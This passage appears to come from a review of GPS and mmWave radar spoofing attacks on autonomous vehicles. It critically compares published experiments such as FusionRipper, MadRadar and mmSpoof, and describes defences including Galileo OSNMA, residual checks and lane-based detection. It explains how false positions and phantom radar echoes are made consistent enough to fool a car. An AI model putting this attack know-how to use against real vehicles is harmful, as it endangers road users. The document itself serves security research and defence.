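FusionRipper's success rates here are far below the 97% and 91.3% in the original paper. The later test was harsher in some ways, since it added position errors three times as large as normal, and it used one fixed pair of settings. Success rates from different papers are therefore not comparable. The comparison within this test also has a weakness, because the inventors of the newer method ran the test and chose its settings.

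Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also report success rates between 85% and 100% on several datasets and three filters. They found the place in a recording where the attack worked best and repeated it there 100 times. The effect is therefore repeatable, but the rates don't measure how often an attack would work at an arbitrary place, and several of the datasets contained only a few suitable situations.

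The work nevertheless supports the earlier finding. A separate team, using its own code, reproduced the take-over effect in Apollo's filter, and the older attack still succeeded against that filter in more than half of its attempts to push the vehicle off the road.

### What the researchers simulated, replayed and drove

Both papers describe results on "real-world" data, but both teams simulated the spoofing by changing the GPS positions in software, after the point where a receiver would have calculated them. They gave legal restrictions as a reason for not transmitting false signals by radio.

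| | FusionRipper | *The Ghost Navigator* |
|---|---|---|
| Generated data | Noise-free drive, used to study the filter | Noise-free drives with different movements |
| Replayed recordings | Six drives | Datasets from Baidu and others, plus the team's own |
| Full driving software in a simulator | Yes, two scenes | No such test reported |
| Real vehicle | No | Yes, at 1 to 4 metres per second on a closed road |
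| GPS signal transmitted | No | No |

A real car steers in response to a false position, which changes what its lidar and motion sensors measure next, but in a replayed recording those measurements are fixed. To account for this, Shen, Won and colleagues ran Apollo's steering software on the Baidu recording and adjusted the lidar and motion data to match the steering. The attack's success rates fell only slightly, to 97.0% and 93.9%. They also ran the complete Apollo software in two scenes in a driving simulator, and the car hit a barrier in one and a stop sign in the other. These crashes show that the rest of the software does not always prevent a crash, but two scenes are too few to estimate a success rate.

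The real vehicle in *The Ghost Navigator* was a small driverless test platform running an educational version of Apollo. The researchers drove it on roads at their institute that were not yet open to the public, fed false positions into its software, and reported that it hit the kerb both on a straight stretch and in a turn. This is the stronger evidence that a false position can steer a physical car, because the lidar, motion sensors and steering all responded to the car's actual movement. But the vehicle moved at little more than running pace, and the paper gives no success rate for these drives.

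*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about a defence that compares the car's position with the lane markings. It also reports that, in another physical test, a car-sized vehicle without this defence left its lane under the attack and had to be stopped by hand.

### The assumptions that critics question

Since nobody transmitted a signal, both success rates depend on assumptions about what a radio attacker could achieve. The most important is how precisely the attacker can set the false position. In FusionRipper's threat model, the attacker drives behind the car and continuously tracks its position. To allow for mistakes, the researchers added random errors to the false positions. Errors of about 6 cm barely changed the results, but errors of about 17 cm lowered the success rates to 84.3% and 74.2%.

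The 6 cm figure combines three smaller errors: 5.4 cm in the attacker's own position, 2 cm in the measured distance to the victim, and 1 cm in the position that the victim's receiver calculates. The 5.4 cm assumes that the attacker's vehicle locates itself as accurately as a Baidu driverless car. The 1 cm comes from the receiver's data sheet, which describes its normal accuracy, not its behaviour when receiving a forged signal. Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose 2025 survey covers 121 papers on sensor attacks, conclude that GPS spoofing is often precise only to within metres, because of noise in the surroundings and because attackers know little about the target's hardware. An error of that size is several times the largest error in the robustness test and exceeds the margin between a car and its lane line.

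Shen, Won and colleagues argued that tracking nearby vehicles is a basic function of any driverless car, so an attacker who owned one could do it. They named business rivals as likely attackers, but acknowledged that they had not tested the tracking on a road. *The Ghost Navigator* also assumes that the attacker can follow the victim's speed and heading. The assumption is not absurd, but it restricts the attack to people with far more equipment and skill than a truck driver with a jammer.

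Both papers also assume that the variance the receiver reports for false positions is similar to that for genuine ones. If the receiver reported a much larger variance, the filter would give the false position little weight. In the worked example above, raising the GPS variance from 0.04 to 0.36 square metres lowers K from 0.5 to 0.1, and a reading 0.3 m from the estimate then moves it by only 3 cm. These experiments do not show whether a forged signal could keep an RTK receiver reporting centimetre accuracy on a moving car.

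Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider the need for uninterrupted spoofing the main bottleneck. A Kalman filter recovers from a brief error, as the laser readings did in the example, so the attacker has to keep the false signal locked onto a moving car. A truck that comes between the two vehicles could end the attempt. The attack also depends on moments of low confidence that the attacker can neither see nor cause, so it is poorly suited to forcing a car out of its lane at a place chosen in advance, though it can still endanger anyone nearby when it works.

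It is also unclear how many cars the findings apply to. Apollo's was the only production filter available to the public, and Shen, Won and colleagues did not know whether Waymo or General Motors used a design with the same weakness. They tested two other public filters, and FusionRipper succeeded in every attempt. But those filters were wrong by 1 to 2 m even without an attack, and random false positions also succeeded against them most of the time, so the results are weak evidence about a well-tuned system. The findings remain relevant to Apollo because Baidu used the same filter from version 2.0 to version 10.0, according to *The Ghost Navigator*.

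Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024) note in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness* that developers of robotic vehicle software often leave out countermeasures because they believe attackers face great difficulties, such as overcoming redundant sensors. The take-over effect is a good argument against relying on redundancy alone, since it makes the filter's outlier test reject the correct sensor. Developers also doubt that attackers can get a precise signal into a moving receiver, and that doubt remains reasonable. Research has done little to settle the matter. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, the original studies had tested only 4 against sensor fusion.

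*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes both attacks as threats to fused positioning, and *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes fusion as vulnerable to spoofing that fits the vehicle's movement. Both papers reasonably cite the earlier experiments as a reason to build detectors, but these citations add no evidence that the attacks work by radio.

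## Authenticating and cross-checking satellite positions

Sensor fusion does not reliably reject a false GPS position, so a vehicle needs other ways to recognise one. Some checks examine the satellite signal itself. Others compare the calculated position with something a false signal cannot change, such as wheel rotation or lane markings.

### Signals that prove their origin

Galileo's civilian service now offers the proof of origin that ordinary civilian GPS lacks. The European Commission (2025) describes Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) as a "digital signature" that satellites send along with their navigation data, which include their orbits and clock corrections. It works in three steps:

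1. The satellite calculates a short tag from its navigation data and a secret key, and broadcasts the data with the tag.
2. About half a minute later, it broadcasts the key. The receiver repeats the calculation on the data it has stored. If the result matches the tag, whoever made the tag had the key while it was still secret.
3. The receiver checks that the key comes from Galileo. A one-way calculation, easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, turns each key into the one before it. The chain leads back to a key that Galileo has signed.

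The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock of its own, because a tag proves nothing once its key is public.

OSNMA makes a satellite signal much harder to invent, but it authenticates the message and not the distance measurement. A valid tag does not prove that the signal came straight from the satellite, so the distance calculated from its arrival time, and therefore the position, can still be wrong. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes a second service that will authenticate the distance measurement. At the time of that notice, the service's operators were still qualifying critical elements of the system. Receivers will need to pick up a signal component in another frequency band, E6, to use it.

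OSNMA entered initial service on 24 July 2025, after a public test that began in November 2021. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, future versions will authenticate more of Galileo's data, as well as the navigation data that GPS satellites broadcast. Receivers could then use Galileo satellites to check GPS data, although the distance measurements would remain unprotected.

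OSNMA adds little to the cost of a new receiver that supports it, and the main expense is replacing old receivers. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* notes that the vast majority of driverless vehicles on the road have hardware that cannot process the new signals. Truck tachographs are an early use, as Ritmico (2025) reports in *Galileo enhances security edge with new authentication service led by GMV*. OSNMA could help a tachograph reject a false time, but it does nothing against jamming, which makes up most of the interference measured on the ground in Poland.

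The American proposal, Chimera (Chips-Message Robust Authentication), would protect the message and the distance measurement together. A GPS receiver measures distance by lining up its own copy of a satellite's code with the incoming one. Chimera would replace small pieces of that code with markers, at positions that depend on a key the satellite has not yet published, so a forger without the key would not know where to put them. The receiver would store a stretch of raw signal, wait for the key, and then look for the markers in the positions the key determines.

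A receiver that relies on the satellite alone would get a key every three minutes, and a car at 20 metres per second covers 3.6 km in that time. A faster version would deliver keys every few seconds but needs a second channel, such as a mobile connection.

Chimera is still experimental. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) planned to test it for one year on a single research satellite, NTS-3, according to AFRL's *Navigation Technology Satellite*. NTS-3 reached orbit in August 2025. AFRL calls Chimera "an extremely robust protection against GPS spoofing for civil users" in a statement quoted by The Cipher Brief, but this is the developer's own forecast.

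In an April 2026 status report, the U.S. Space Force (2026) listed the old L1 C/A signal as the fully operational civilian signal and the newer L2C as pre-operational. Neither carries Chimera, which was designed for a third signal, L1C. The Department of Transportation is responsible for drawing up requirements and a strategy for authenticating civilian GPS. A US advisory board has recommended a service similar to OSNMA for receivers with an internet connection, according to the RNT Foundation's *Galileo OSNMA Initial Service is now Operational!* (2025).

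### What the antenna and receiver can notice

A receiver can also look for physical signs that a signal did not come from space. Genuine signals arrive from many points in the sky, while signals from a single transmitter on the ground all arrive from the same direction. A receiver needs at least two antennas to detect this difference.

Suppose a car has two antennas on its roof, one 10 cm in front of the other. The signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both at the same moment. The signal from a satellite straight ahead and 30 degrees above the horizon reaches the front antenna first and travels another 8.7 cm to the rear one. That is almost half of a GPS signal's wavelength of about 19 cm, so the receiver can measure the phase shift. With eight satellites in view, it should find a range of shifts. If all eight are the same, the signals probably come from one source.

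This method needs antennas and electronics that most cars lack. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) lists complex hardware and heavy computation among its drawbacks. Reflections from buildings make the measured directions less accurate, so the method works best under an open sky.

Checking the signal's power is much cheaper because it needs only one antenna. A sudden rise in strength, or a signal stronger than any satellite could produce, may indicate spoofing. But genuine signals also change strength abruptly when a car passes under a bridge or between tall buildings. Loosening the detection limit to avoid false alarms in cities means missing spoofed signals of normal strength.

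A car can check its GPS signal against one recorded by a trusted receiver elsewhere. Civilian receivers can record the encrypted military GPS signal without being able to read it. If the car's recording contains the same hidden pattern as the trusted receiver's, the signal is very likely genuine. Mohammadi and colleagues consider this method effective but too demanding in hardware and computation for large numbers of cars.

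*GPS-IDS* (Abrar, Yousseef and colleagues, 2024) describes another proposal, in which cars exchange their raw measurements of distance to satellites over short-range radio. Two cars in different places should measure different distances, so measurements that match too closely suggest a shared false source. The scheme works only when other equipped cars are nearby.

Phones and many cheap receivers do not give software access to the detailed signal data that these checks need. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, add that most signal checks can only raise an alarm, because they do not provide an alternative position.

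### Comparing GPS with the car's own movement

Every modern car measures its speed at the wheels and its rate of turn with a gyroscope. From these, software can calculate how far the car moved in the last second and in which direction. Two successive GPS positions give a second answer to the same question. The difference between the two is called the residual:

residual = movement according to GPS − movement according to the wheels and motion sensors

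On a bend, the software calculates the residual separately for two directions, such as east and north. On a straight road, one number is enough. Here are four seconds of a normal drive, in which the car slows slightly:

| Second | Wheels and motion sensors | GPS | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 m | 15.4 m | +0.4 m |
| 2 | 15.0 m | 14.7 m | −0.3 m |
| 3 | 14.5 m | 14.6 m | +0.1 m |
| 4 | 14.0 m | 13.7 m | −0.3 m |
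| Total | 58.5 m | 58.4 m | −0.1 m |

The largest residual is 0.4 m, but the totals differ by only 0.1 m. Random GPS errors largely cancel, because an error that makes one step too long makes a later step too short. A false position that drifts steadily away from the car produces residuals that point the same way, so their total keeps growing even when each one is small. A good detector therefore adds up the residuals over time instead of judging each second alone.

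The check needs only software and sensors that the car already has, but its precision depends on those sensors. If worn tyres make the wheel sensors overstate distance by 1%, then at 15 metres per second the residual is off by 0.15 m every second, always in the same direction. A detector must tolerate at least that much error, so it will be slow to detect a very gradual drift.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured the residual, the difference between the movement measured by GPS and the movement predicted from the car's sensors, when there was no attack. In recordings of a Honda test vehicle in the San Francisco Bay Area, it reached 1.79 m, which they used as a fixed limit. For smaller, repeated errors, they added a second limit that follows the average and spread of recent normal residuals.

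They then altered the recorded GPS positions in software to simulate 25 attacks of each type. The method found between 98.9% and 100% of the false readings and wrongly flagged up to 1.4% of the normal ones. At ten readings a second, 1.4% would mean about eight false flags a minute if they were evenly spread. The reported accuracy of 98.38% for gradual attacks cannot be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of the detection rate (100%) and the share of normal readings correctly passed (99.18%), so it cannot be lower than both.

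### Learned detectors and real false signals

Abrar and colleagues created a dataset with actual spoofed GPS signals, which several later studies have used. They recorded it in Tucson, Arizona, on a one-tenth-scale model truck that steered itself by GPS. Their detector reached an F1 score of up to 94.4%, a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, and responded 56.5% faster than the check built into the truck's Kalman filter.

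Two detectors from 2026 learn from the same recordings how residuals develop over time. One is the subject of Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*. The same team presented the other in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026). For each detector, the team trained on the first recordings and then tested the finished version elsewhere without adjusting it:

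| Test recording | *Evidence Modeling*: false alarms | *Evidence Modeling*: average delay | *Evidence Encoding*: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| University campus, same data family as the training | 0.3% | 3.5 s | 0.9% |
| A park where trees partly blocked reception | 1.3% | 19 s | 12.6% |
| One continuous drive | 12.7% | 35 s | 3.2% |

The percentages are the shares of normal readings wrongly flagged as attacks. Each detector does well where its training data came from but has a false alarm rate above 12% in one of the other places, and that place differs between detectors. The truck recorded about one reading a second, so a rate of 0.3% means about ten false alarms an hour and 12.7% means more than 450.

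The delays are also long for a car, which travels 380 m in 19 seconds at 20 metres per second. In the park, the *Evidence Modeling* detector confirmed only three of the four attacks.

Learned detectors did not always beat simpler methods. On the continuous drive, the truck's built-in filter check found both attacks with an average delay of 25.5 seconds and no false alarms. In the park, a standard neural network had a lower false alarm rate than the *Evidence Encoding* detector (9.0% against 12.6%). When Sabir and colleagues removed the running total from the *Evidence Modeling* detector, it found only half the attacks on the campus recordings, and the average detection delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds.

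More training cannot fix the weaknesses in the data. A small truck that steers by GPS alone moves differently from a full-size car with fused positioning. In the two larger sets, the researchers recorded normal driving and attacks in separate sessions, so a detector may partly learn to tell the sessions apart. Only the continuous drive, with 636 readings and two attacks, includes the change from genuine to false signals.

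### A second position from phone networks

Motion sensors can show that a GPS position has drifted, but their own errors build up over time. Liu and Papadimitratos corrected for this with positions from nearby Wi-Fi and mobile phone transmitters. Their software fits a smooth path through the most recent of these positions, keeps it consistent with the measured speed and acceleration, and checks whether the GPS position is plausibly close to the path.

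They tested the method on replayed driving data with simulated attacks and simulated network positions. They also mounted Android phones in a vehicle and drove it through real false signals at Jammertest 2024, an organised field test in the Norwegian village of Bleik. The version that used only network positions detected 81% to 96% of the false positions in the simulation but 36% to 54% in the field, with false alarms on 5% to 15% of normal readings in both tests.

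The village had few transmitters, and the phones received a new network position only every 3 to 10 seconds. Motion data improved detection by up to 32% in the field, compared with 7% in the simulation. The full system also provides a replacement position, which was typically off by about 2 m in the simulation and by about 36 m in the field. The field position was more accurate than the false GPS position, which was typically off by 170 m, and it was good enough to tell a driver which road they are on, but far too coarse to keep a car in its lane.

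This is one of the few direct comparisons between simulated and real attacks, and a good reason to be cautious about the high detection rates in purely simulated studies. The two tests also differed in location, sensors and network coverage, so the difference between the attacks explains only part of the gap.

### Comparing the position with the lane

When a false position makes a driverless car leave its lane, its camera shows the lane markings moving away from where they should be. LD3, which Shen and colleagues published in 2023, checks for this by comparing two calculations of the car's distance from the lane centre, one from the fused position on the detailed map and one from the lane lines in the camera image.

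If the map position puts the car 0.10 m to the left of the lane centre and the camera puts it 0.25 m to the left, the difference is 0.15 m. LD3 subtracts a fixed allowance for normal disagreement from the difference and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. With an allowance of 0.3 m, the total stays at zero. LD3 raises an alarm only when the total exceeds a limit, so a brief misreading of a lane line does not trigger one.

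LD3 checks the fused position rather than the GPS reading because ordinary GPS is noisy, and comparing it directly with the lane would cause false alarms. The fused position is normally accurate to centimetres, so a difference of half a metre is meaningful. The car also steers by the fused position, so the check still works after the take-over effect has set in.

Shen and colleagues tested LD3 by applying the FusionRipper attack in software to 562 traces from four recorded drives on Korean local roads and motorways. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms. On average, the car was less than half a metre off course at the time of detection, so it had not yet touched a lane line. In normal driving, the map and camera positions never differed by as much as 0.6 m. An earlier detector called SAVIOR, which compares a vehicle's movement with a physical model, did only slightly better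 than guessing on the same traces. SAVIOR was designed for small vehicles such as drones, where an attack may shift the position by 5 to 10 m, but a shift of 1 to 2 m is already dangerous for a car.

The perfect score is strong evidence that lane markings can expose this kind of error, but weaker evidence that LD3 would work well in everyday use. The traces come from only four drives, too few to show how often LD3 would raise a false alarm over a million kilometres of worn paint, snow, roadworks and low sun. The researchers also calculated what the camera would have seen during an attack by adjusting its normal readings.

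LD3 again made no errors in four driving-simulator scenarios. It was also tested on a car-sized test vehicle driving at 2 and 4 metres per second in a car park, with false positions entered directly into the vehicle's software. With LD3, the vehicle stopped within 0.1 m of the lane centre.

LD3 needs no new hardware in a driverless car, which already has cameras and a detailed map. It measures only sideways position, so it cannot detect a false position along the road. It also needs visible lane lines and a trustworthy camera image. In the recordings used to test FusionRipper, lane lines were missing in only 0.8% of successful attacks, but many smaller roads have no markings.

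*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection* uses camera footage to check whether the car is turning, stopping or driving straight, as GPS implies. The researchers used driving clips from Tokyo to train a model that processes images and text, then tested it on their own recordings from Tuscaloosa, Alabama. They altered the GPS positions in software. The system caught all 10 false turns and all 20 clips in which GPS showed a stationary car moving. Of 60 clips in which GPS showed a moving car standing still, it caught 53 or 56, depending on the model.

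Comparing GPS speed with the speedometer would reveal most of the stationary and moving cases without the model, and the system uses that comparison to decide when to call it. Each call took about half a second on a data-centre processor and used 14 to 16 GB of memory, which is a lot for a car. The results include no false alarm rate for normal driving. The method does not target a slow drift within the lane, so it is better suited to detecting wrong-turn attacks on navigation than attacks that push a driverless car off the road.

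### What the car should do after an alarm

The best response to GPS spoofing depends on which sources of guidance are still reliable. If the car has a driver, the software can warn them, stop using GPS for automatic manoeuvres such as motorway exits, and leave them to steer by sight.

When a detector flags possible spoofing, a driverless car can first stop using GPS in its position estimate. This reduces accuracy only slightly while the laser matching works, so occasional false alarms are acceptable. Rejecting GPS is not enough, however, if the false signal has already corrupted the fused position.

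In that case, Shen and colleagues argue that the car should brake to a stop in its own lane, because pulling over would require an accurate position, which the car no longer has. LD3 slows the car at 4 m/s², so stopping from 26 m/s, the typical speed in the motorway recordings, takes about 6.5 seconds and 85 m. The car still has to steer while it brakes, so LD3 combines the camera's lane position with the map position and gives less weight to whichever has been pulling the car further from the lane centre.

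The car needs this steering as well as the alarm. Shen and colleagues also tested a version that detected the attack and braked hard but kept relying on the map position. In one motorway recording, more than 75% of the attacks still pushed the car far enough to leave the road. With LD3's steering, no attack did so in any recording. Four of the 562 cars briefly crossed a lane line, and all of them stopped inside their lane.

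Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, especially if the drivers behind are too close. A false alarm rate of 1% might be tolerable if the car responds by ignoring GPS for a few seconds, but it would be unacceptable if the car responds with an emergency stop.

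## False echoes in mmWave radar: distance and speed

Radar has one advantage over a satellite receiver against false signals because it measures echoes of its own signal and can compare what it receives with what it has just sent.

### How a chirp measures distance

The simplest kind of radar sends a short pulse and times the echo to measure distance. Another kind transmits continuously at one frequency and measures an object's speed from the slight change in frequency of the reflected signal. It cannot measure distance because a constant tone has no beginning or end to time. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) describes FMCW radar as a combination of the two. It transmits continuously while steadily raising the frequency in sweeps called chirps.

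By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. Its electronics mix the outgoing and incoming signals, which produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. Engineers call this difference the beat frequency. The further away the object is, the later its echo arrives and the higher the beat frequency:

beat frequency = sweep rate × delay

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

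Suppose a car is 75 m ahead. The signal travels 150 m there and back, which takes 0.5 microseconds. If the chirp rises by 10 MHz every microsecond, the radar is transmitting 5 MHz higher when the echo arrives, so the beat frequency is 5 MHz. The radar uses this frequency to calculate the delay and then the distance. Cheap electronics can easily record a 5 MHz tone, whereas the 77 GHz wave itself oscillates about 15,000 times faster.

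With several objects ahead, the mixed signal contains one tone for each. A Fourier transform, a calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, separates them. A motorcycle at 78 m would add a tone at 5.2 MHz. How close together two objects can be before their tones merge depends on the bandwidth, the total range of frequencies in the chirp:

distance resolution = speed of light / (2 × bandwidth)

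If the chirp in the example lasts 15 microseconds, it covers 150 MHz and the resolution is 1 m, so the radar can tell the motorcycle from the car. The newest car radars can use up to 4 GHz of bandwidth and separate objects about 4 cm apart, according to *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023).

### How a series of chirps measures speed

Now suppose that the gap to the car is closing at 30 metres per second. The movement raises the frequency of the echo through the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching siren:

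frequency shift = 2 × closing speed / wavelength

At 77 GHz the wavelength is 3.9 mm, so the shift is about 15 kHz, or 0.3% of the 5 MHz beat frequency. A stationary car 23 cm closer would change the beat frequency by the same amount, so the radar cannot separate speed from distance with a single chirp.

The radar instead compares the phase of the tone, meaning the point it has reached in its cycle, from one chirp to the next. If a chirp starts every 20 microseconds, the car comes 0.6 mm closer between two chirps, and the signal's path there and back becomes 1.2 mm shorter. The distance measurement is far too coarse to register this, but 1.2 mm is 31% of a wavelength, so the phase turns by 31% of a cycle. From this the radar calculates the speed:

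speed = wavelength × share of a cycle / (2 × time between chirps)

The result is again about 30 metres per second. In practice the radar sends a group of chirps, usually 256, and applies a second Fourier transform across the group to measure how fast the phase changes. The group in this example lasts about 5 milliseconds, which lets the radar distinguish speeds that differ by 0.4 metres per second.

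The phase repeats after every full cycle, so the radar can measure speed without ambiguity only up to the wavelength divided by four times the interval between chirps, which is 49 metres per second here.

The radar finds an object's direction by comparing the phase of its echo at several antennas, much as a GPS receiver with two antennas can. An object off to one side is slightly further from one antenna than from the next, and the phase difference gives the angle.

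### Why a false echo can pass as real

A radar also receives reflections from the road, guard rails and parked cars, so software must decide which signals to treat as objects. It usually sets a threshold for each candidate signal based on the average strength of the signals around it. If the surroundings average 1 unit and the threshold is five times the average, an echo of 20 units counts as a detection. Near a guard rail that raises the average to 5 units, the threshold rises to 25 and the same echo no longer counts. Another program then groups neighbouring detections into objects and discards isolated ones.

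A radar's distance measurement does not establish where a signal came from. A signal that resembles the radar's own chirp and arrives with a suitable delay produces the same steady tone as a reflection, and software converts that tone into a distance. Signal strength gives little protection. The radar's signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so doubling the distance makes the echo 16 times weaker. A signal from another transmitter travels only one way, so doubling the distance makes it only 4 times weaker. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) argues that a false signal can therefore overpower the genuine echo without extra amplification.

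Timing is a greater obstacle. Hunt and colleagues calculate that an error of 20 nanoseconds moves a false object by 3 m. A false echo also has to keep its timing consistent across many chirps and many groups of chirps to look like one object.

False detections also occur without any attacker. A radar signal can bounce off a second surface on its way back, which makes an object appear in the wrong place, and other cars' radars can interfere. Tracking software removes many of these false detections because they flicker or move implausibly. A deliberate false echo can be steady, so checking for implausible movement matters more than checking for flicker.

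### Why changing the distance alone is not enough

Distance and speed come from two separate measurements, and in real traffic they must agree. Suppose a car 60 m ahead brakes at 10 metres per second squared, a full emergency stop, while the car behind keeps its speed:

| Time since braking began | Distance | Closing speed from the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 0 m/s |
| 1 s | 55 m | 10 m/s |
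| 2 s | 40 m | 20 m/s |
| 3 s | 15 m | 30 m/s |

Between the first and second seconds, the gap shrinks by 15 m, which matches an average closing speed of 15 m/s. If an attacker changed only the delay of the echo, the distances could follow the table while the phase still showed a closing speed of zero. Software that compared the change in distance with the measured speed could reject the object without using another sensor.

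Early demonstrations produced false echoes whose distance and speed were inconsistent. Komissarov and Wool point to experiments published in 2019 and 2021 that changed the measured distance but not the speed. According to Ordean and Garcia, those experiments used a wired connection to a 24 GHz radar. *mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes another prototype, which worked at 5.8 GHz, where changing the distance also changed the measured speed at random.

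This consistency check protects only vehicles whose software performs it, so a phantom object with inconsistent distance and speed could still affect a simple system. Manufacturers rarely publish how their radars filter detections.

### A consistent phantom, sent through a cable

Komissarov and Wool were the first of these teams to design their experiment around making the false distance and speed consistent. One software-defined radio acted as the car's radar and a second produced the false echoes. The researchers changed the delay and phase of the echoes so that the measured speed matched the rate at which the distance changed.

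They ran two scenarios 15 times each. In the phantom emergency stop, the radar measured a vehicle that started 60 m ahead and closed to zero distance in about 3.5 seconds, with the deceleration used in the table above. In the phantom acceleration, a vehicle at a constant distance appeared to pull away. A car using adaptive cruise control might brake in the first scenario and speed up towards the vehicle ahead in the second.

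The measured speeds stayed very close to the intended ones. The distances scattered more, mainly because the radios used a bandwidth of only 28 MHz, which by the formula above gives a resolution of about 5 m. This scatter would probably shrink with a radar of normal bandwidth.

The more serious limitation is that the signals travelled through 15 m cables instead of open air. The researchers calibrated the system so that the cables represented a 60 m gap. There were no reflections from a road or other cars, and the real distance could not change. The radios also worked at 1 GHz. A 77 GHz wave cycles 77 times faster, so the same timing error shifts its phase 77 times as much. The experiment shows that an FMCW radar cannot tell a well-made false echo from a real one using its measurements of distance and speed. It does not show that anyone could produce such an echo on a road, and it did not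 test whether a car would brake in response.

### Over the air

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, had already sent false signals through open air to a commercial 60 GHz radar. The radar was on the roof of a Lincoln MKZ that the University at Buffalo had equipped for automated driving. The car drove through a car park at about 16 km/h, past stationary roadside transmitters. The researchers then passed the radar's detections to Baidu's Apollo software to see how they would affect its driving decisions.

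The researchers constructed five scenarios. With a phantom obstacle ahead, Apollo did not set off when a traffic light turned green. With the phantom further away and a free lane beside it, Apollo planned a path around it. A phantom that came closer made Apollo brake hard in one scenario and change lanes in another. The last two scenarios combined phantom objects with a false position for a real obstacle, which appeared about 4 m to the side, slightly more than the width of an American motorway lane.

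This is the only one of the main radar studies that tested how the false signal affected driving decisions, but the test was less complete than the paper's description of "fatal" attacks suggests. Some scenarios assumed speeds of about 50 km/h, three times the real car's speed. No collision took place, but the researchers inferred that the car would have hit the obstacle. The car also had cameras and lidar, but the decisions in the experiment were based on the radar's detections. The researchers already knew the radar's settings from its data sheet, and they gave examples rather than a success rate.

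Komissarov and Wool also criticised the study for imitating speed only by moving the phantom from one measurement to the next, which would leave the inconsistency described above. Sun and colleagues do explain how to change the phase as well, but their accounts of the five scenarios report the phantoms' distances and not the speeds the radar measured for them, so the published results do not settle the disagreement.

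Ordean and Garcia moved the test to 77 GHz, the band that modern cars use. They placed two stationary radars about 4 m apart, with one as the target, and created several phantom objects in different directions. They also raised the general noise level until real objects fell below the detection threshold, by the same mechanism as the guard rail in the earlier example.

The phantom objects moved towards the radar at about 0.016 metres per second. The paper converts this to 0.5 km/h, which is almost nine times too high but still slower than walking. The target radar's chirps were so long that, by the formula for the highest measurable speed, it could not measure more than about 1.9 metres per second without ambiguity, which is too low to follow normal traffic. The experiment is good evidence that false signals in the 77 GHz band can reach a radar by air and appear as objects, but weak evidence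 that they could imitate a braking car.

Vennam and colleagues built mmSpoof, a device that returns the radar's own signal with a small change in frequency. An FMCW radar calculates distance from a frequency difference, so this shift changes the distance it measures. The device does not need to generate its own chirps, so the returned signal keeps most of the original's features. The researchers could control the false distance and speed separately.

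They tested it outdoors against a commercial radar. With the radar and the device both stationary, they made the false distance and speed follow chosen patterns, and the radar's measurements matched them closely. They reported false distances at a range of up to 100 m. In another experiment, they mounted the radar on a moving Toyota Camry, kept the device stationary and recorded the true distance with lidar. Over more than 400 measurements, the median error was about 1.8% for distance (about half a metre at 30 m) and 2.7% for speed.

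The paper calls these results "success rates" of 98.23% and 97.34%, but the figures are 100% minus the error. They measure accuracy, not how often attempts succeeded or whether any car reacted. The largest distance error was about 7%, and a few speed measurements were about 10% off.

The mmSpoof paper refers to commercial radars, but its spoofing experiments used only one model, which worked at 24 GHz. Older car radars used this band, and a vehicle that also had a 77 GHz radar would still measure the real distance with that second radar. The paper also calls mmSpoof the first truly wireless attack on an mmWave radar, despite earlier tests by Sun and colleagues and by Ordean and Garcia. The main advance of mmSpoof was to control distance and speed together over the air, with one side moving.

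### Without advance knowledge, and between moving cars

Most earlier experiments assumed that the attacker knew the radar's settings. Knowing the car's model, or having bought an identical car, may not be enough to learn them. Two vehicles of the same make and model are unlikely to have exactly the same radar settings, according to *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate* (Kingery, 2024), a Duke University article on the work of a group led by Miroslav Pajic, one of the developers of MadRadar.

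Hunt and colleagues designed MadRadar to remove the assumption. The system determines the settings from the radar's own transmissions, which Kingery says takes less than a quarter of a second. The researchers then produced three kinds of error:

- They added a car that was not there.
- They hid a real car by raising the noise around its echo.
- They combined the two, so that a real car seemed to be somewhere else and moving differently.

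The simulations of full-scale car radars gave the most precise results. In 90% of cases the false object was within 1.09 m of the intended distance and 0.12 metres per second of the intended speed. Hiding a car worked less consistently. The radar's chance of detecting the car fell steeply beyond about 25 m, where the false signal became as strong as the car's own echo. Nearby cars reflect much more strongly and are harder to hide, which reduces the danger somewhat because a missed car at close range leaves the least time to brake.

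The physical prototype was much less precise. The researchers could not afford 77 GHz equipment, so they built a stand-in for the car's radar from a software-defined radio that worked at 1.5 GHz. In 100 trials over the air, 90% of the false objects were within 9.67 m (about two car lengths) of the intended distance and within 1.80 m/s of the intended speed. However, the stand-in had a resolution of only 6 m, and a simulation of the same low-cost equipment predicted slightly larger distance errors than the experiment produced. This agreement makes the full-scale results more credible, but those results still come only from simulation.

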